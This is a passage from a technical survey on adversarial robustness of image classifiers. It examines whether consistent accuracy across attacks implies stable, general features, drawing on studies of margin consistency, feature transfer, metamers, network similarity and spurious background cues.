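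Dai and colleagues checked the regularised networks for gradient masking by listing the accuracy under each of AutoAttack's components. For the L-infinity network at 8/255, the figures are 51.56% for APGD-CE and 48.84% for each of the other three. They conclude that accuracy is consistent across attack types and that the penalty doesn't appear to obscure gradients. But the figures never rise from one attack to the next in any of the six tests, and those for FAB-T and Square Attack are always identical, so they are almost certainly running totals from attacks run in sequence, as on RobustBench. If so, the identical figures mean that Square Attack caused no further errors, which is some evidence against masking, but they don't show that four attacks independently reached the same accuracy. The check also covers only L-infinity and L2 changes, while the largest gains were against spatial distortions.

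### A small drop does not prove stable features

The theorem shows that low variation implies a small rise in loss. The converse is false, as a hypothetical model with two features shows. Its first feature is 2 for ships and −2 for frogs, and no permitted change moves it by more than 0.5. An attacker can push the second feature anywhere between −100 and 100. The final layer gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, so the total score for a ship never falls below 1.5. The model has 100% accuracy under every attack, but its variation is at least 200.

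Steady accuracy across attacks can't show that all of a model's features are stable. Even the features that the final layer uses could be unstable without affecting accuracy, because two of them might change in opposite directions and cancel out. An unstable feature that the final layer ignores does no harm until someone keeps the feature extractor and trains a new final layer for another task. If the feature predicts the new labels, the new layer may rely on it and make the model less robust.

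An extractor that returns the same numbers for every picture fails in the opposite way. Its variation is zero under any threat model and its accuracy is the same under every attack, but with ten equally common classes that accuracy is 10%. Dai and colleagues mention such extractors as a case in which the expansion function exists trivially. The penalty on variation needs the ordinary loss beside it because a model that had learned nothing could satisfy the penalty perfectly. The ten points of clean accuracy that the L-infinity network lost may be a mild form of the same effect, although Dai and colleagues suggest only that a smoother decision boundary fits some pictures less well.

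A steady result should therefore be read alongside the accuracy level and a direct measurement of the features, and that measurement must account for scale. Dividing every class score by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged but cuts the variation of the scores to a tenth. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every feature a variance of 1, but the definition of variation doesn't include this adjustment. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, the penalty cut variation from 4.90 to 0.98 for L-infinity training, and some of that fall may reflect smaller scores. Smaller scores alone can't explain the better accuracy against spatial distortions, because scaling all the scores down equally doesn't change any predictions.

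### Margin consistency

Variation is an average over the whole data set, so it doesn't show which decisions are fragile. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues study a property of robust networks that can identify individual fragile decisions. They compare two quantities for each picture. The input margin $d_{\text{in}}$ is the size of the smallest change to the picture that alters the model's answer, and computing it exactly is intractable for a deep network. The logit margin $d_{\text{out}}$ is the highest class score minus the second highest, and the network produces both scores whenever it classifies a picture.

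The logit margin is related to a distance in feature space. The final layer is linear, so the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is flat there, and with straight-line distances a picture's features lie at

$$\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|w_i-w_j\|_2}$$

from it, where $f_i(x)$ is the score for class $i$ and $w_i$ is the list of weights that produces it. If the denominator is the same for every pair of classes, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the nearest boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues found that using the exact distance instead made little difference to their results for most models.

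A model is margin-consistent if both margins put all pictures in the same order:

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1)\le d_{\text{in}}(x_2)\iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1)\le d_{\text{out}}(x_2).$$

They prove that this is exactly the condition under which the logit margin can identify fragile decisions without error at every budget. Suppose three pictures have input margins of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and logit margins of 1, 3 and 6. At a budget of 0.03, an attack can succeed on only the first two, and any logit-margin cut-off between 3 and 6 separates them from the third. If the logit margins were 1, 6 and 3 instead, no cut-off would separate them.

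Real models are consistent only to a degree, which Ngnawé and colleagues measure with Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of picture pairs that the two margins put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and without ties, 0.74 means that 87% of the pairs agree. To estimate input margins, they ran the FAB attack on 10,000 test pictures without limiting the size of the change and recorded how far each picture had to move. As a check, they compared accuracy under AutoAttack to the share of correctly classified pictures with margins above 8/255. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and 0.48 for CIFAR-100 models.

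The test covered 19 CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100 models, all trained for L-infinity robustness. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models. Its last column gives the share of robust decisions that the test wrongly flags when the cut-off is set to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

| Model from | Robust accuracy | Kendall's $\tau$ | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli and colleagues (2021) | 51.06% | 0.82 | 13.26% |
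| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 67.31% | 0.74 | 17.60% |
| Xu and colleagues (2023) | 63.89% | 0.43 | 83.42% |
| Ding and colleagues (2020) | 41.44% | 0.28 | 82.56% |

$\tau$ ranged from 0.68 to 0.81 for the other CIFAR-10 models and from 0.74 to 0.85 for the CIFAR-100 models. Ngnawé and colleagues found no link between margin consistency and robust accuracy. The network from Xu and colleagues has the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19, but its scores poorly predict which of its decisions an attacker can overturn. Both weakly consistent networks come from training methods that work directly on the input margin, which may be a coincidence, since there are only two.

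A limit on how fast features can change doesn't guarantee margin consistency either. Suppose the logit margin can be at most 100 times the input margin. Two pictures with input margins of 0.01 and 0.05 could then have logit margins of 1 and 0.5, which are within their limits of 1 and 5 but reverse the order. Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that margin consistency arises when the feature extractor roughly preserves distances near the decision boundary, up to a constant factor. They found that the distance between a picture's features and those of its nearest adversarial example correlated with both margins, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

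Training a small additional network on 5,000 examples to predict the input margin from the features improved the results for both weakly consistent networks. For the network from Xu and colleagues, Kendall's $\tau$ rose from 0.43 to 0.62 and the false-alarm rate fell from 83.42% to 33.00%. For the other, $\tau$ rose from 0.28 to 0.57 and the false-alarm rate fell to 51.13%. The features thus contained information about fragility that the class scores did not reflect, which is another case in which a model's outputs give incomplete information about its features.

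Margin consistency also reduces the computation needed to estimate robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 pictures, chose a cut-off from the results and applied it to the logit margins of the full test set. For the strongly consistent models, the estimates were within about 3 points of the accuracy under AutoAttack, but for the two weakly consistent models they were off by 11.1 and 14.7 points.

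Under this test, a decision is brittle if the picture lies within the budget's distance of the boundary, under one norm. This is more precise than inferring brittleness from a large drop between attacks, as people often do. A decision's distance from the boundary doesn't determine whether it is correct. The method gives no guarantee for an individual picture, and gradient masking could distort the input margins because they come from FAB.

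Ngnawé and colleagues measured margin consistency on ordinary test images and left specially crafted inputs to later work. The adversarial examples from their own attack, FAB, had very small logit margins, but this is expected because FAB searches for the nearest point across the decision boundary. If the allowed perturbation is large enough, an attacker can push an image well past the boundary, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with their picture of a panda.

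## Evidence that robust models learn more general features

Low variation shows only that a model's features are stable, not that they are useful. Premise 4 of the argument from consistency is that only a model with stable, generally informative features would be this robust. Supporting it therefore also requires evidence that robust models' features are informative, preferably for tasks and data not used in training. The best evidence dates from 2019 to 2023, and most of it comes from comparing adversarially trained networks with standard ones.

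### Training pictures made from a robust network

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues tried to isolate the features a robust network uses and pass them on to a new network. Their experiment on CIFAR-10 had four steps.

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 against L2 changes of up to 0.5.
2. For each training picture $x$, they took another training picture at random and altered it by gradient descent until the robust network's features for it nearly matched those for $x$. If $g$ returns the numbers that enter the final layer, the aim was
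$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$
3. They gave the altered picture $x_r$ the label of $x$.
4. They trained a new network on the altered pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks.

They chose each starting picture at random, so anything in it that the robust network ignores is unrelated to the label. Only the features that the robust network uses should predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

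| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Made from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Made from the standard network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row never trained on an adversarial example, but it kept about 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.25. The results were the same when the new network and the source network had different architectures, so the pictures do not simply encode the source network's weights.

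A robust network's features are thus enough to classify most ordinary pictures, as premise 4 requires. But the standard network's features gave slightly higher clean accuracy, so the robust features were not more informative on CIFAR-10 itself. The new network was also much less robust than the source network, with an accuracy of 21.85% at the full budget compared with 70.90%. Part of this drop came from the difference between altered and ordinary pictures. At a budget of 0.25, the new network scored 62.49% on test pictures altered by the same procedure, 14 points more than on the originals.

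A second experiment shows how informative non-robust features can be. For each picture, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class, made a small L2 change that caused a standard network to predict that class, and relabelled the picture to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

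| How they chose the new class | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second row is more striking because the visible content of its training pictures always points to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from what people can see would label every dog as the next class and score close to zero. Goh found that robust features leaking into the altered pictures could explain a little of the accuracy in the first row, but such leakage would lower accuracy in the second.

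When the researchers used a robust network to make the changes, the corresponding CIFAR-10 accuracies were only 25.2% and 5.8%. Changes of size 0.5 rarely alter a robust network's answer, so they add little that predicts the new label. The network that scored 5.8% had instead learned from the visible content, and it scored 65.5% when the researchers shifted every test label to the next class.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained on mislabelled pictures kept 55% and 44% accuracy even on the new pictures in CIFAR-10.1, so good test accuracy doesn't show whether a network's features are robust. If robust features are more general, the advantage has to appear in some other measurement.

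### The same data under other learning methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, looked for such an advantage by changing the learning method. Ilyas and colleagues had used only supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn features without labels:

- contrastive learning, which makes the features of two altered copies of the same picture similar;
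- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of a picture;
- a diffusion model, which removes noise.

They trained a network with each method on the constructed pictures, then trained a linear classifier on its features and measured accuracy. To allow for differences between the methods, they divided by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original pictures:

$$\text{relative usefulness}=\frac{\text{accuracy with constructed pictures}}{\text{accuracy with original pictures}}.$$

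They define the usefulness of a set of features as its worst result across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, so pictures made from a robust network gave at least 79% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave, whatever the method. On Tiny-ImageNet, the worst result was 0.672 for robust features and at most 0.134 for non-robust ones.

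Non-robust features made from the other kinds of network did not transfer to other training methods either. A contrastive network trained on images made by attacking another contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy, but networks trained on those images with the other three methods reached between 10.09% and 18.71%, where chance is 10%.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method and "essentially uninformative" under the others. The first claim is well supported, but the second seems too strong because of how they built the data. A non-robust picture stays within an L2 distance of 0.5 from an unrelated starting picture and looks like it, while a robust picture can change without limit and ends up looking like the picture whose label it carries. A network trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern instead of the visible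 object, and the linear classifier can't use a pattern the network hasn't learned. A low score therefore shows that the method missed the pattern, which may still carry information about the class.

The robust features' score matters more for premise 4. Four quite different methods all learned useful features from pictures that contained mainly what a robust network had used, which is evidence that robust features are useful beyond the training objective that produced them.

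The same study weakens a related claim, that robust features are enough to make a model robust. Li and colleagues used standard training on images made from a network robust to L2 changes. Under AutoAttack, the new networks had 18.93% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 12.37% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

The researchers call the earlier robustness false, but the L2 result is nearly the same as the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD at the same budget. The better-known 48% was for half that budget. The L-infinity test is also harder than the one the source network was trained for, because changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.87.

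The results for the other learning methods are stronger evidence. With images from an L-infinity-robust source, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 3.52% for supervised learning, 2.73% for masked image modelling and 0.23% for contrastive learning. Contrastive learning produced almost no robustness even though it could use the features, as its relative usefulness of 0.791 on CIFAR-10 shows.

Even within supervised learning, robustness depended on details of training. On one set of robust pictures, adding random flips and crops raised accuracy under L2 attack from 8.24% to 19.49%, while clean accuracy rose only from 77.82% to 81.79%. So a network's robustness depends both on the features in the data and on how the network learns and combines them. This doesn't contradict premise 4, which is an inference from robustness to features, not the reverse. But it means low robust accuracy is poor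 evidence that a model's features are uninformative.

Both dataset experiments compare robust source networks with standard ones. Neither compares sources that differ in how consistent their accuracy is across attacks.

### Transfer to new tasks

A more practical test of generality is to reuse a network's features for a task it has never seen. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained some ResNets on ImageNet normally and others adversarially with L2 changes, then applied them to twelve other image datasets. In fixed-feature transfer, they kept the network unchanged and trained only a new linear classifier on its features. In full-network transfer, they continued training the whole network on the new task.

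Earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better. The robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet, so there was reason to expect them to transfer worse. The table gives eight of the twelve results, each an average over ten runs.

| New task | Standard, fixed features | Robust, fixed features | Standard, full network | Robust, full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
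| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

With fixed features, the robust networks scored higher on all twelve datasets, by 5.2 points on average. More than half of the total gain came from the two CIFAR datasets, and on three others the gain was below a quarter of a point. When the whole network could adapt, the average gain was 0.8 points. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting objects and tracing their outlines, at least when the researchers picked the best training budget.

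The choice of budget matters a lot for premise 4. Salman and colleagues chose the budget separately for each collection, using one set of random seeds to choose it and another to measure accuracy. The best L2 budget was 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100. For the other ten collections, the best budgets tended to be about ten times smaller. Increasing robustness beyond the best budget made the features less useful for the new task.

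They think this happens because adversarial training removes fine detail. If two classes differ only in a single pixel, by less than the training budget, a standard network can tell them apart, but a robust network can't because it has learned to ignore changes that small. Telling one aircraft model from another may require such detail.

CIFAR images avoid the problem partly because they are small. A 32-by-32 image must be enlarged to about 224 by 224 to fit an ImageNet network, which turns each pixel into 49 and makes L2 distances between images about seven times as large. A budget of 3.0 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to roughly 0.43 on the original. When Salman and colleagues shrank all twelve datasets to CIFAR size before enlarging them again, the curves of accuracy against ImageNet accuracy became much more alike, which supports this explanation.

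Salman and colleagues also found evidence that robustness and accuracy affect transfer separately. When they trained one architecture at a budget of 3, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.66% to 56.78%, but its accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 rose from 96.08% to 97.27%. Among six architectures trained at that same budget, the ones with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, with an $R^2$ of 0.97. They describe the reason robust networks transfer well as an open problem.

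This is the best evidence that robust training can produce more general features. The robust and standard networks it compares all learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, so the result may not hold for large pretrained vision models, which learn from much bigger collections. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) did not repeat this comparison, because it trained every network adversarially on the new task. DINOv2's score on ImageNet-UA already suggested that robust training is not the only way to handle unfamiliar changes.

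### Inverting and editing features

Transfer results show that the features are useful but not what they contain. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined this by turning features back into pictures. They started from one picture, $x_1$, and searched for a change that would give it the features of another picture, $x_2$:

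$$\min_\delta\ \|g(x_1+\delta)-g(x_2)\|_2.$$

With a standard ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like $x_1$, even though its features nearly matched those of $x_2$. The network can therefore produce nearly identical features for two images that look nothing alike. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the result came to look like $x_2$.

Some of this follows directly from adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes. A small change should therefore not give an image of a ship the features of a frog. But when the researchers limited the size of $\delta$, they could not bring the robust network's features close to the target until the limit was far above the training budget. Adversarial training had therefore also affected how the features respond to changes much larger than those it covered.

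Inversion also worked for pictures of classes absent from the training data and for structured random patterns. These results are the study's most direct evidence of generality, because they mean the features retain visible information that the original task did not require.

The same method also allowed some editing of pictures. Raising a single number in the robust network's features added a recognisable visual element to a picture, and raising the same number added the same element to other pictures. In the standard network, this usually produced patterns that meant nothing to a person. Engstrom and colleagues also blended two pictures by moving gradually from one picture's features to the other's and inverting the features at each step.

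These results compare robust networks with standard ones, and most of them rely on visual inspection of images. Recognisable images are weak evidence about any particular model, as the cat-like features of the defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed.

### Human tests with model metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran a test on volunteers instead of relying on researchers' own impressions. A model metamer is an artificial picture or sound that produces nearly the same activity as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they started from noise and altered it by gradient descent until the activity matched. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognise the object in the metamer.

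Volunteers sorted natural pictures and metamers into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks in the main tests, the volunteers' accuracy fell as the metamers came from later stages of the network, and it was close to chance for the last stages. The networks still classified these metamers correctly, as the method ensures. Volunteers' accuracy at identifying spoken words also fell with later stages for metamers from two speech-recognition networks.

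Feather and colleagues found that some changes to a network's training or architecture made its metamers easier for people to recognise, but in every model they tested, metamers from late stages remained much harder to recognise than natural pictures or sounds. Some of these changes did not improve the model's robustness, so metamer recognisability and robustness measure partly different things. This counts against using robust accuracy as a stand-in for human-like features, as people sometimes do when they cite Tsipras and colleagues' observation about robust models and human perception. Feather and colleagues compared models with different architectures and training, but did not sort them by how well their results agree across attacks.

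Feather and colleagues also found that people recognised a model's metamers more easily when other models recognised them too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network.

### Similarity between robust networks

*If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), by Jones and colleagues, reports that adversarial training tends to lead different networks to much the same features. If this were true of every network, we could infer a good deal about what a network had learned from the fact that it was robust.

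Comparing networks on ordinary photographs can make them look more similar than they are. Dog fur and dog ears usually appear together, so a network that relies on fur and another that relies on ears will both respond to most dogs. Jones and colleagues therefore used inverted pictures, which contain mainly the features that one network uses. If a second network relies on other features, it will respond differently from the first. On this test, networks with different architectures were less alike than researchers had thought, but they became more alike as they became more robust.

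*A better index of similarity*, a post by Jones, reports that a robust network also became more similar to networks that were not robust. This may be because standard networks use many of the robust features alongside others. If so, having these features does not set robust networks apart, and the word "only" in premise 4 is hard to defend.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) supports the main finding with a different measure, the extent to which input changes that don't affect one network's features also don't affect another's. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised this measure for pairs of networks with different architectures. It also raised the measure at every layer when one network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. The second result is closer to evidence of general features because the two networks had learned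 different tasks.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, October 2025) retests these findings, confirming some and reversing others. The networks had L2 training budgets from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. Klabunde et al. used four measures of feature similarity to compare pairs of networks trained on the same data at the same budget.

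| What they compared | ImageNet | 100-class subset and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Features on ordinary pictures | More similar as robustness rose | A significant link on only one of the four measures |
| Features on inverted pictures | More similar as robustness rose | More similar as robustness rose |

The greater similarity on inverted pictures therefore looks dependable, but the similarity on ordinary pictures depends on the data.

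On average, the networks' predictions for ordinary pictures agreed less often as robustness rose. This was less expected, because robust networks that had converged on one solution should give the same answers to the same pictures. Robust networks are less accurate, but they disagreed far more often than the differences in their accuracy required.

Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer. When they retrained that layer, the networks' predictions became more alike. Two robust networks can thus have similar features and still make different decisions, so robustness doesn't determine how a network uses those features.

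Klabunde et al. and Jones et al. compare networks at different levels of robustness, and the study of shared invariances compares adversarially trained networks with standard ones. In the 2025 retest, a network's level of robustness is its training budget, not the spread of its accuracies under several attacks.

### Level of robustness and consistency across attacks

Comparing robust networks with standard ones varies the level of robustness, not its consistency across attacks. Gomes's undefended ResNet-18 was perfectly consistent, with 0% accuracy under PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack. The networks that transferred better or gave recognisable inversions kept more accuracy under attack than standard networks, but they also differed in training procedure and clean accuracy. These experiments give no evidence that the better features are linked to agreement between attacks.

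A direct test would compare networks that have the same accuracy under the strongest attack but differ in consistency across attacks. Gomes's Adversarial Interpolation network scored 76% under FGSM and 39% under AutoAttack. A suitable comparison network would have the same architecture, similar clean accuracy and the same 39% under AutoAttack, but perhaps 45% under FGSM. Researchers could train a new final layer on each network's features for a range of unfamiliar tasks. If the more consistent network did better in most such pairs, consistency would be evidence about the features beyond what the lowest accuracy provides. None of the studies of transfer, inversion, metamers or similarity makes this comparison.

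There is also no strong reason to predict the result. When two networks have the same true robust accuracy, the gap between each network's accuracy under a weak attack and under a strong one depends largely on how easily the weak attack can follow that network's loss surface. A network that looks more robust under FGSM than it is might have poorer features, or similar features and a more irregular loss surface.

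The closest existing experiment concerns consistency across threat models. Dai and colleagues trained two networks on L2 changes, one of them also for low variation. The two were almost equally robust to L2 changes alone, but the low-variation network was far more robust to spatial distortions. This result doesn't show whether the steadier features would be more useful for a new task, and a feature extractor can lower its variation by discarding the fine detail that Salman and colleagues found some tasks need.

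## Models that withstand attacks and still rely on the wrong features

Robust networks often learn features that are useful for other tasks, but a network can withstand attacks without them. It only needs features that predict the label in the given pictures and that the permitted changes can't alter much, and a picture's background can be such a feature.

### A background that no attack can erase

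Suppose a dataset in the CIFAR-10 format has equal numbers of ships and frogs, and the top half of every picture is a plain background patch. The patch's pixel values are 0.8 for ships and 0.2 for frogs in 95% of the pictures, and reversed in the other 5%. A classifier that ignores the object averages the 1,536 values in the patch and outputs "ship" if the average is above 0.5.

To change this classifier's answer, an attacker has to move the average by 0.3. L-infinity changes of 8/255 move it by at most 0.031, and L2 changes of 0.5 move it by about 0.013. Shifting the picture up or down by three pixels replaces 3 of the patch's 16 rows, which moves the average by at most 0.15.

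| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 95% |
| Any attack with L-infinity changes of 8/255 | 95% |
| Any attack with L2 changes of 0.5 | 95% |
| Vertical shifts of up to three pixels | 95% |
| New pictures in which the patch matches the class only 5% of the time | 5% |

The attack results are correct as well as consistent. True robust accuracy is 95%, and a simple calculation is enough to certify it. The gradients are not masked, since they lead straight to the decision boundary and accuracy falls to zero once the L-infinity budget exceeds 0.3. The patch's brightness meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a robustly useful feature. When scaled to 1 and −1, it has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and an attacker at 8/255 lowers that by only about 0.1. Unlike a constant feature extractor, this classifier is also accurate on ordinary test pictures.

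The first three premises of the argument from consistency hold for these threat models, but the conclusion is false. Premise 4, that only a model with stable, generally informative features would be this robust, must therefore be wrong. The feature is stable, but it is a shortcut, which predicts the label only while the usual correlation lasts.

A developer can't tell from the first four rows whether a classifier relies on the shortcut or recognises the objects and errs on 5% of pictures for unrelated reasons, because either could produce those rows. This is so even if the data is to blame for the shortcut, as a defender of the inference can argue. The classifier does generalise to new pictures from the same source, and an undefended network might well have learned the same shortcut.

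The original test set can reveal the model's reliance on backgrounds because it contains some ships on dark patches. When a tester scores those pictures separately, the model's accuracy is 0%. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses this measure, called worst-group accuracy, to detect such reliance. The tester has to suspect the background already to know how to group the pictures.

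### Spurious cues in adversarially trained networks

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, investigated whether adversarial training pushes models towards shortcuts. They distinguish core features, which determine the label, from spurious features, which merely accompany it in the training data. Their theory concerns a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from normally distributed features $X$ using weights $\theta$. Its expected squared error under attack is

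$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\Big]=\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the expected squared error without an attack, and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ is the furthest an attacker can move the prediction. For L2 and L-infinity attackers, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the same norm as for the earlier linear classifiers. Against an L1 attacker it is the largest absolute weight.

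An invented example shows why the norm matters. Suppose that in the training data three spurious features always equal a core feature, and a fourth is always three times the core feature. The three models below make identical predictions on unaltered data. The last three columns show how far one unit of budget moves each model's prediction.

| Features used | Weights | L1 attacker | L2 attacker | L-infinity attacker |
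|---|---|---|---|---|
| The core feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The core feature and three equal spurious ones | 1/4 each | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The large spurious feature | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Spreading a model's weight over several spurious features forces L1 and L2 attackers to spread their budgets too. This doesn't help against an L-infinity attacker, who can change every feature by the full amount. A larger spurious feature helps against all three attackers, because the model can give it a smaller weight.

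Simulations by Moayeri and colleagues followed this pattern. With two core and three spurious features, training against L1 or L2 changes put more weight on the spurious features as the allowed changes grew larger. Training against L-infinity changes did so only when the spurious features were larger in scale. When the researchers broke the spurious correlations, models that used all the features were more vulnerable than models restricted to the core ones. They acknowledge that their theory is limited because it treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input and describes the goal of adversarial training, not what a finite training set produces.

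They then tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, half trained on L2 changes and half on L-infinity changes. The networks came from the collection that Salman and colleagues released with their transfer experiments, so the same family of models can transfer well and still rely on backgrounds.

One test used ImageNet-9, whose images show objects from nine broad classes pasted onto new backgrounds. The background gap is the accuracy with backgrounds from the same class minus the accuracy with random backgrounds. Nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L-infinity networks had a larger gap than the standard networks. The ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

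Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the standard network did. In both tests, the gaps grew almost steadily with the training budget.

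Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures, which complicates such comparisons. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided accuracy on unfamiliar pictures by accuracy on ImageNet. For ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to the whole picture, the ratio was about the same for robust and standard networks. For ObjectNet, which shows household objects in people's homes, the ratio was lower for robust networks. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious correlations that ObjectNet breaks. Backgrounds are probably part of the explanation, but ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

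They also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the damage. As the L2 training budget grew, the networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the surroundings. L-infinity training had the same effect on a ten-class dataset, but not on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the background is a larger-scale cue when there are few classes and their surroundings differ greatly, which would fit their theory.

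A further experiment shows that a shortcut can raise robust accuracy. The researchers added 0.25, about eight times the usual L-infinity limit, to the red values of most CIFAR-10 pictures in five classes and to the green values of most pictures in the other five. They trained networks normally and attacked them on test pictures with the same colour cue. Networks had higher accuracy under attack when the cue was more reliable, and the differences in robust accuracy were up to four times as large as those in clean accuracy. Someone who saw only the attack results might have concluded that the more robust networks had learned better features.

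In an exception that Moayeri and colleagues could not explain, some L-infinity networks with a wider ResNet design relied on backgrounds less than the standard network did. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) offer a possible reason in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They trained a linear classifier, altered the training data with one gradient step against it, and trained a second classifier on the result. L-infinity changes reduced reliance on the spurious feature when its correlation with the label was moderate. They could also reduce it under a strong correlation if the core feature separated the classes more easily than the spurious one. When the spurious feature was the easier one and the correlation was severe, both L2 and L-infinity changes could increase reliance on it. Ordinary adversarial training gave similar patterns, but all the experiments used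 linear models and synthetic data.

A defender could also argue that the training data matter more than the training method. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites ImageNet research that reached this conclusion about spurious features, but *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* cites a study in which adversarial training reduced robustness on certain unfamiliar datasets. It would be too strong to say that adversarial training always increases reliance on shortcuts, especially for L-infinity changes. But Premise 4 requires the much stronger claim that robustness rules out shortcuts, which is hard to reconcile with the results for all ten L2 networks on Waterbirds.

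The extra test is to keep the object and change the background, then compare the robust model's relative loss of accuracy with a standard network's. This detects only reliance on backgrounds. Reliance on a colour cue or a hospital's marking on an X-ray requires a separate test.

### Keeping an answer when the right answer has changed

Robust accuracy assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label. If one does, a model that keeps its answer is wrong, although the usual scoring counts it as right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such a picture an invariance adversarial example. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the class that people assign to picture $x$. If the model $f$ classifies $x$ correctly, an altered version $x^*$ is an invariance adversarial example when

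$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\ne\mathcal{O}(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,$$

and people can still assign $x^*$ to some class.

The problem arises because the usual norms don't match human judgement. Suppose a change of size 0.35 turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, while another of size 0.4 leaves it a 3. A model robust only up to 0.3 may fail on the harmless change. A model robust up to 0.4 gets that one right but must also call the 5 a 3, so no choice of robustness limit rules out both errors. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that avoids this conflict everywhere is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

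They tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes to find a close match. It then altered the test digit to resemble that match as closely as the L-infinity budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

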